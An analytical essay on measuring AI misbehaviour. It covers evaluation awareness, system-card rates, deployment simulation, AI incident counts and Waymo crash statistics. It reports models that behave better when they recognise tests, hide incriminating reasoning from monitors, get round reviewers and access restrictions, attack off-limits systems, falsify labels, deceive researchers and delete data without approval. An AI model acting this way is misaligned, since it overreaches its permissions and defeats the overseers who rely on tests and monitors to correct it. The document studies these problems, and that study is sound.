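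The models took the same tests before and after training, so a change of test cannot explain the fall. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered that reasoning to make a test seem more likely, and more common when they made it seem less likely. Schoen's team therefore could not rule out that evaluation awareness had caused part of the improvement.

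Anthropic ran a similar check on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose misbehaviour rate on the company's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%. When researchers weakened an internal signal linked to recognising tests, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Altering a model's internal workings can have side effects, so 8% is not a reliable estimate of how often the model misbehaves in real use, but the rise does show that the 0% result was not due to good behaviour alone.

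### From one system card to the next

Developers publish the results of their safety tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced in September that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives some misbehaviour rates from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Misbehaviour tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
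|---|---|---|
| Trying to get past an automated reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Working around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking an off-limits system during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causing unwanted outcomes in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Falsifying data labels (Apollo Research's test) | 36% | 0.17% |

OpenAI wrote the first two tests after it finished training Astra, so the model cannot have been trained on them. The office figures come from runs without OpenAI's usual instructions to the model about when to ask for approval. In runs with those instructions, which are closer to what users would experience, the rate fell only from 8.0% to 3.0%.

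Each row compares two models on the same test, but soon afterwards, on 22 September, OpenAI published results from slightly updated versions of five of the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 5% to 7.3% on the first test in the table and from 55.4% to 59.6% on the third. These increases came from the revisions or from chance, not from the model becoming less aligned. OpenAI also retested Astra, which again scored zero on both tests, so its rates were still lower than Sol's.

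Longer series are less reliable. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare scores across system cards, because policies, graders and datasets change. It also went from tracking six categories of misbehaviour in coding work to tracking 11. A chart that took one headline rate from each card would combine results from different tests without correcting for the changes between them.

Designers also tend to choose scenarios that existing models fail. In one set of prompts designed to extract dangerous biological information, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI says it expected older models to do badly because it had built the prompts to defeat them. Suppose two models each give in to 10% of all such prompts, and one model's failures don't predict the other's. On a test made only of prompts the older model failed, the failure rate would drop from 100% for the older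 model to about 10% for the newer one, although the two are equally easy to manipulate.

The rates also do not always fall. Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in alignment and slightly behind the earlier Mythos Preview. It then described Mythos 5.1 as "a slight regression on overall misaligned behavior" in an automated audit. Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, but Anthropic also found that it was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested.

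### How well models recognise tests

Joe Needham and colleagues directly measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts of both kinds, drawn from 61 sources, and asked how likely each transcript was to be a test. A model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination would score 1. Overall, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. On transcripts of AI agents using tools, the best model scored 0.95.

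*EvalDetectBench* (2026) used 12 judge models and 13 benchmarks and found scores above 0.75. It also found that asking every model the same questions can understate a model's ability by up to 0.08. A small rise in score from one model to the next could therefore come from wording that happens to suit the newer model.

A model's ability to recognise tests matters less if it cannot tell what each test is for. If alignment tests looked just like tests of programming skill, a model would have to behave well in both to be sure of avoiding detection. Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026), in METR's *Notes*, used AI agents to investigate 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart.

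The ability to recognise a test is different from the tendency to think about it unprompted. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines both in four models, using simulations of research work at an AI company built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Results differ greatly between models and tests. On prompts from the MASK honesty test, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found explicit signs of awareness in at most 0.2% of the outputs of six open models. In Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested in its reasoning in 41.1% of runs, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At the highest setting, GPT-6 Astra did so in 50.6% of runs.

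A model's written reasoning gives only a lower limit on how often it recognises a test, because the model may not mention that it has recognised one. Anthropic found evidence of this in Mythos 5. A year earlier, it had withheld the full results of one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the model often said it was being tested, and probably recognised the scenarios even when it did not say so. A chart of published scores would have a gap for Haiku 4.5, and filling it with a low rate of misbehaviour would be a mistake.

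### Can awareness explain Astra's improvement?

The most realistic test in Astra's system card used 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI employees' past work. GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra continued each task from the same point, and an automated monitor graded the results. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without approval, in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's. If the flags are independent, the 53% fall has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 69%, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

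Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. If awareness prevented all serious misbehaviour, and both models would otherwise misbehave at the same rate on every task, Astra's higher awareness would reduce serious flags by only about 7% (90.4/97.2 ≈ 0.93). When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Awareness could explain the improvement only if Astra often recognised the test without showing it in its reasoning, or recognised it mainly in the tasks most likely to elicit misbehaviour.

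The same reasoning applies to Apollo's test of falsified labels, where the rate fell from 36% for Sol to 0.17% for Astra. For awareness alone to produce that fall, Astra would have had to recognise the test in more than 99.5% of runs, and Sol in none. Astra's written reasoning suggests it recognised the test far less often, but because the test repeated a single scenario, Astra could have recognised it in nearly every run without writing that down. Apollo had three days for its tests and concluded that, because Astra was so often aware of being tested, its low rates were not substantial evidence of either alignment or misalignment.

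Awareness of being tested can also raise the measured rate. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises with apparent internet access. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, and in two of 500 when they more explicitly prohibited using it. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly judged the targets to be fake, the test would overstate the danger in real use. AISI has not established whether this was the case, and notes that in past incidents models from other developers had wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated.

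The monitor may also have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour than Sol's, because it relied largely on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's was less likely to contain incriminating information. If two models misbehaved equally often but the monitor caught 90% of cases for one and 45% for the other, the second would be flagged half as often. OpenAI expects that many highly destructive actions would be obvious from the actions alone, so this problem should matter most for subtle misbehaviour. Still, less visible misbehaviour is a second alternative to good behaviour as an explanation for fewer flags, and removing runs with signs of evaluation awareness does not rule it out.

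Even a test this large can miss rare misbehaviour. The monitor also has a higher category for misbehaviour that is part of a broader plan, and it flagged no such cases for either model. Zero cases in 54,218 tasks is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about one in 18,000. Over a million tasks a day, that would mean up to 55 cases.

### Checking forecasts against real use

OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on ChatGPT conversations. The researchers removed the old model's reply from a real conversation, generated a new one with the candidate model, and used fixed grading instructions to count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they applied the same instructions to that model's real conversations. The study covered about 1.3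 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, and the researchers committed to their main predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at its results after release.

When GPT-5.2 judged whether transcripts came from tests or real use, it classified almost 100% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

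The simulations also predicted changes in use better than OpenAI's usual tests, a set of challenging prompts chosen because earlier models had responded badly to them. Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on types of disallowed content whose rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, while the challenging prompts did so 54% of the time, which is close to chance. The comparison covered harmful content, not deception or sabotage, but it is direct evidence that a falling rate on a difficult test can be a poor guide to the rate in use.

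Predicting the rates themselves was harder, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers may be able to fix.

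For GPT-5.4, the simplest forecast, that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, did about as well as simulation across the 20 categories, because many rates barely changed. Simulation did better on eight of the 11 categories that changed substantially. The rates also varied while a single model was in use, typically by more than they changed from one model to the next, though updates to the system's instructions may have caused some of this variation. A forecaster who compared one week of each model could easily mistake this variation for a trend.

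Simulations must stay realistic as models improve. In Astra's coding tasks, 9.6% of simulated runs showed awareness, compared with 0.76% of the original runs, a much wider gap than in the ChatGPT study. Several models had produced the original runs, so the simulation may not explain the whole gap. OpenAI puts more weight on a test in which another model tried to pick the real run from a pair. It chose the simulated run 42.6% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The figure was 49.5% in an earlier coding study, but that study used a different model as the judge, so the two results do not establish that simulations have become less realistic.

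Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. Williams and colleagues repeated it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their predictions of which of two models would misbehave less were right 63.9% of the time, and their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. OpenAI says that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and presents it as a complement to adversarial tests. Those tests can reveal what a model might do in a rare but dangerous situation, even if they are poor at estimating how often it will happen.

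### The model OpenAI did not release

Less than four weeks after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) says the company had expected a major improvement, especially at working without human help. But the model reportedly tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

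A forecaster who extended the fall in misbehaviour from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra would have expected GPT-6.1 to misbehave even less. Instead, it misbehaved often enough in alignment tests to stop its release. Each new model involves new training, and training that makes a model more persistent or independent can undo earlier gains in alignment. The result also counts against the most pessimistic view of alignment tests, because they revealed the misbehaviour even if GPT-6.1 recognised that it was being tested.

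Such decisions affect the trend the public sees. Suppose six successive candidate models have misbehaviour rates of 10%, 12%, 8%, 14%, 6% and 10%. The first three and the last three both average 10%, so training is not making models safer. If the developer releases only models that misbehave less than the last one released, the published series is 10%, 8%, 6%. The decline is real for customers, who never use the rejected models. But it is weak evidence about the next candidate, which the company may already be using internally while it runs the tests.

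Selecting models by test results also cannot remove those that behave well only in tests. Suppose that, of 100 candidates, 60 behave well everywhere, 20 behave well only when they recognise a test, and 20 misbehave everywhere. Rejecting every candidate that fails would remove the last 20 and raise the share of models that behave well only in tests from 20% to 25%. After its own security incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that reliably finding the most concerning behaviours before release "remains challenging". To project improvement from one model to the next, a forecaster would need results from a fixed set of tests for both rejected and released candidates, and rates of misbehaviour in real use to check them against.

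## Incident counts and accident rates

Checking safety tests against real use requires a record of the failures that occur in use. The best-known public records of AI failures are incident counts, which are rising fast, but a count can rise simply because more people use AI. A rate accounts for this by dividing the number of events by exposure, the number of opportunities for something to go wrong, such as miles driven. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, publishes a crash rate, which has stayed far below that of human drivers.

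### What goes into an incident count

The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects reported cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. It lists 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 for 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a separate monitor, whose monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026. In *TIME*, Booth (2026) cited the AIID's growth to argue that AI's potential for harm had become clearer.

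Both records depend on the press. The AIID's editors work from published reports, including some that the public submits. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a system that uses only news articles. Language models sort the events into "incidents", in which AI leads to actual harm such as injury, property damage or a violation of rights, and "hazards", in which it plausibly could.

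The AI Incident Database (AIID) gained 109 entries from February to April 2026 and 148 from May to July. At least 13 of the 148 concern Kosovo. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) explains that reports of AI-generated election videos there prompted a search back through the local press, and warns that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurred. Many new entries describe events from earlier years, so the totals for past years keep changing.

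In November 2024 the OECD replaced its older software for classifying events with language models, and it is still relabelling earlier entries. The monitor also adds articles to an event for only four days. It is likely to count later coverage as a separate event, so a story that stays in the news can raise the count more than once.

A simple formula separates the main influences on a count:

reported incidents = uses × harmful events per use × share reported

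The table uses invented numbers.

| Year | Uses | Harmful events per million uses | Harmful events | Share reported | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 million | 10 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| 2025 | 300 million | 6 | 1,800 | 12% | 216 |
| 2026 | 900 million | 3 | 2,700 | 15% | 405 |

Reported incidents quadruple, although each use has become 70% less risky. If the editors also began accepting near misses in 2026 and found 200, the count would reach 605 without any further change in the technology. Total harm rises in this example, which matters to the people who deal with the consequences. But the count exaggerates the increase, and it would mislead anyone deciding whether a particular use had become more dangerous. The count can also understate harm if reporters lose interest in failures that have become routine.

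Driverless cars provide a test of the AIID's counts, because California requires companies to report collisions during testing. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the AIID's entries and found a correlation of only 0.12 between the monthly figures. The AIID's count was roughly flat from December 2020 to November 2024. Its incidents per million miles appeared to fall, but the decline was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.27). Dividing by miles corrects for growth in driving, but not for the count's weak correlation with reported collisions.

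The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This share adjusts for press interest in AI, but not for how much AI is used. For example, more stories about company valuations would lower the share even if AI products were no safer.

### How Waymo's rate is built

Waymo's main measure covers crashes in which anyone was reportedly injured, inside or outside its car and regardless of fault. US regulators require the company to report such crashes. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The matched human rate is 3.77, so Waymo's is 82% lower. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes, compared with Waymo's 183 or so.

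The human baseline comes from police records and traffic estimates for the areas where Waymo operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on surface streets and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. The human rate is much higher in San Francisco (6.71) than in Phoenix (1.95). Waymo also assumes, based on a federal estimate, that police records miss 32% of injury crashes. Correcting for this raises the human rate by 47%, but Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate without the correction.

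Accident rates must also be in the same units to be comparable. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing them with human crashes would make an equally safe driverless car look twice as dangerous. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles for human drivers too.

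Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), their study of the first 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes. A later study extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles. Waymo's releases at about 170 million and 220 million miles both reported an 82% reduction, the same as the latest figure.

This stability is less informative than it looks because each release includes all the earlier miles. If Waymo's injury-crash rate over the latest 51 million miles had risen from 18% to 30% of the human rate, the cumulative reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 80%. A forecaster would learn more from separate results for each period or software version, though smaller samples would make them noisier.

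The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published an outside check of Waymo's crash record in July 2026. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* excluded duplicate reports and incidents too minor for most people to report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, close to the company's own estimate, and 68% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and Waymo's rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate, though the Austin sample was small.

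Critics can also question the comparison with average human drivers, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles addressed the age of the cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest vehicles.

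A comparison with professional drivers was less favourable to Waymo. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found 15.5 crashes per million miles for Uber drivers in San Francisco and 14.1 for Waymo's early driverless service. But Waymo had driven only about a million miles there, so its figure is based on roughly 14 crashes, and the comparison did not separate crashes that caused injuries from the rest.

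In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) identify the more general problem that the company with the best data also has an interest in the result. Waymo reduces this problem by letting outsiders download its crash records and mileage. Other driverless-car companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate a comparable rate.

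### From city streets to freeways

The 82% figure is an average over particular cities and kinds of crash. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles, so the average would fall if Waymo did more of its driving in places like Los Angeles, even if its cars performed as before in each city.

Much of the benefit comes from intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles and human drivers would have had about 404. Leaving those crashes out reduces the overall advantage from 82% to about 73%. For front-to-rear crashes, the advantage is 48%. Freeways have no ordinary intersections, so there is no good reason to expect an 82% advantage there.

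The human baseline excludes freeways, and Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 and that a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. The DMV called the repeated incursions into work zones an imminent hazard to public safety. It had already imposed a restriction after similar incidents in May, but the incursions continued despite Waymo's corrective steps.

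Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide, its second freeway halt of the year. City service continued. The suspension exposes a failure that the record on surface streets could not have predicted, which shows a limit to how well the crash rate on those streets holds under other conditions. It doesn't overturn the street record or establish that Waymo's freeway crash rate is worse than a human driver's.

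An injury-crash rate also excludes dangerous conduct that injures no one. A car that enters a closed work zone counts only if it crashes and someone is hurt. The AIID had already listed Waymo cars entering freeway construction zones in April 2026, and another blocking an ambulance in Austin. Incident databases measure frequency poorly, but they can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to include in a rate.

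### Zero events in *n* miles

Rare outcomes are harder to measure because a short record without any is weak evidence. If an event happens independently at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is

(1 − *r*)^*n* ≈ *e*^(−*rn*).

Setting this to 5% gives *r* = −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*, so zero events in *n* miles rules out any higher rate at 95% confidence. The same calculation, with tasks in place of miles, gave the limit on rare misbehaviour in OpenAI's coding simulation.

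*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the death rate for human driving in the United States at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. The table uses 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles and, for injury crashes, Waymo's human baseline of 3.77 per million miles.

| Claim about a driverless car | Events seen | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer injury crashes than human drivers | 0 | 0.8 million |
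| Fewer deaths than human drivers | 0 | 240 million |
| Fewer deaths than human drivers | 1 | 380 million |
| At least 82% fewer deaths | 0 | 1.3 billion |

Gathering evidence about deaths takes about 300 times as much driving as gathering evidence about injury crashes. Waymo has driven more than 240 million miles, but the national death rate is not a matched baseline because it includes freeways and country roads. The company says it has not driven enough to compare fatal crashes separately, so it combines them with serious-injury crashes. In this combined category, it had about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. That 95% reduction is encouraging, but applying it to deaths alone means assuming that Waymo's serious crashes are no more likely to be fatal than those of human drivers.

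The system may also change before it has driven enough miles. At Waymo's recent pace of four million miles a week, 240 million miles takes more than a year. Waymo releases new software in that time, so anyone who pools the miles has to assume that the later versions are no more dangerous than the earlier ones.

### A denominator for AI agents

General-purpose AI agents have no obvious unit of exposure comparable to miles driven. Researchers could count messages, tokens, tasks or hours of operation, but the risk per unit varies widely, since suggesting a recipe is very different from altering a company's database. Tokens are especially unreliable because reasoning models use many more of them for the same job, so harm per token could fall without any improvement in safety.

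*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tried to build an AI counterpart to deaths per vehicle mile by dividing an index of incidents by an index of usage. The incident index combined AI Incident Database entries, lawsuits and two AI companies' reports of banned accounts and harmful content. The usage index combined business spending with the numbers of users, messages and tokens. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose to 3.8 times its initial level and the usage index to 19.3 times, so the ratio between them fell by about 80%. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks.

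The direction of this result is fairly robust, since removing any one data source still left the ratio between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. The size of the decline depends heavily on the choice of numerator and denominator. AIID incidents relative to business spending on AI fell to 8.7% of their initial level in two years. The only comparison within a single company set OpenAI's moderation actions and reports against ChatGPT messages, and that ratio fell only to 87.5% of its initial level in one year. Better detection could have hidden some improvement in the OpenAI figures, while growing underreporting could have exaggerated the improvement in the AIID figures. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that three annual data points cannot establish a statistical trend and that their incident index mixes actual harms with attempts that companies blocked.

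Records of agent incidents also lack the denominator needed to calculate an accident rate. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 public disclosures, such as a report that a coding agent on the platform Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. Actual harm occurred in 24% of the cases in which a generative AI system acted. Removing the ten largest sources of reports raised that share to 40%. Kumar and colleagues stress that neither figure is a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agent runs ended without an incident.

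For general-purpose agents, no one appears to have published a rate of real-world harm with a defined event, a count of comparable tasks and a matched human baseline. OpenAI's misbehaviour rates are measured per message, but they count conduct that a grader flagged, whether or not it hurt anyone.

A closer equivalent to Waymo's rate would cover one kind of work. For example, a developer could report unauthorised deletions per million coding sessions in which the agent had permission to change live data. Employers would have to record the same mistakes by human programmers doing similar work, and outside auditors would need access to the logs. Results for coding would not apply to agents that handle payments, just as Waymo's street record did not apply to freeways.

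Agents could accumulate exposure much faster than cars. By the formula above, three million sessions without an unauthorised deletion would rule out a rate above one in a million. But the formula assumes independent events, and copies of one model share weaknesses. A new attack could make thousands of agents fail on the same day, after millions of sessions in which none had encountered it.
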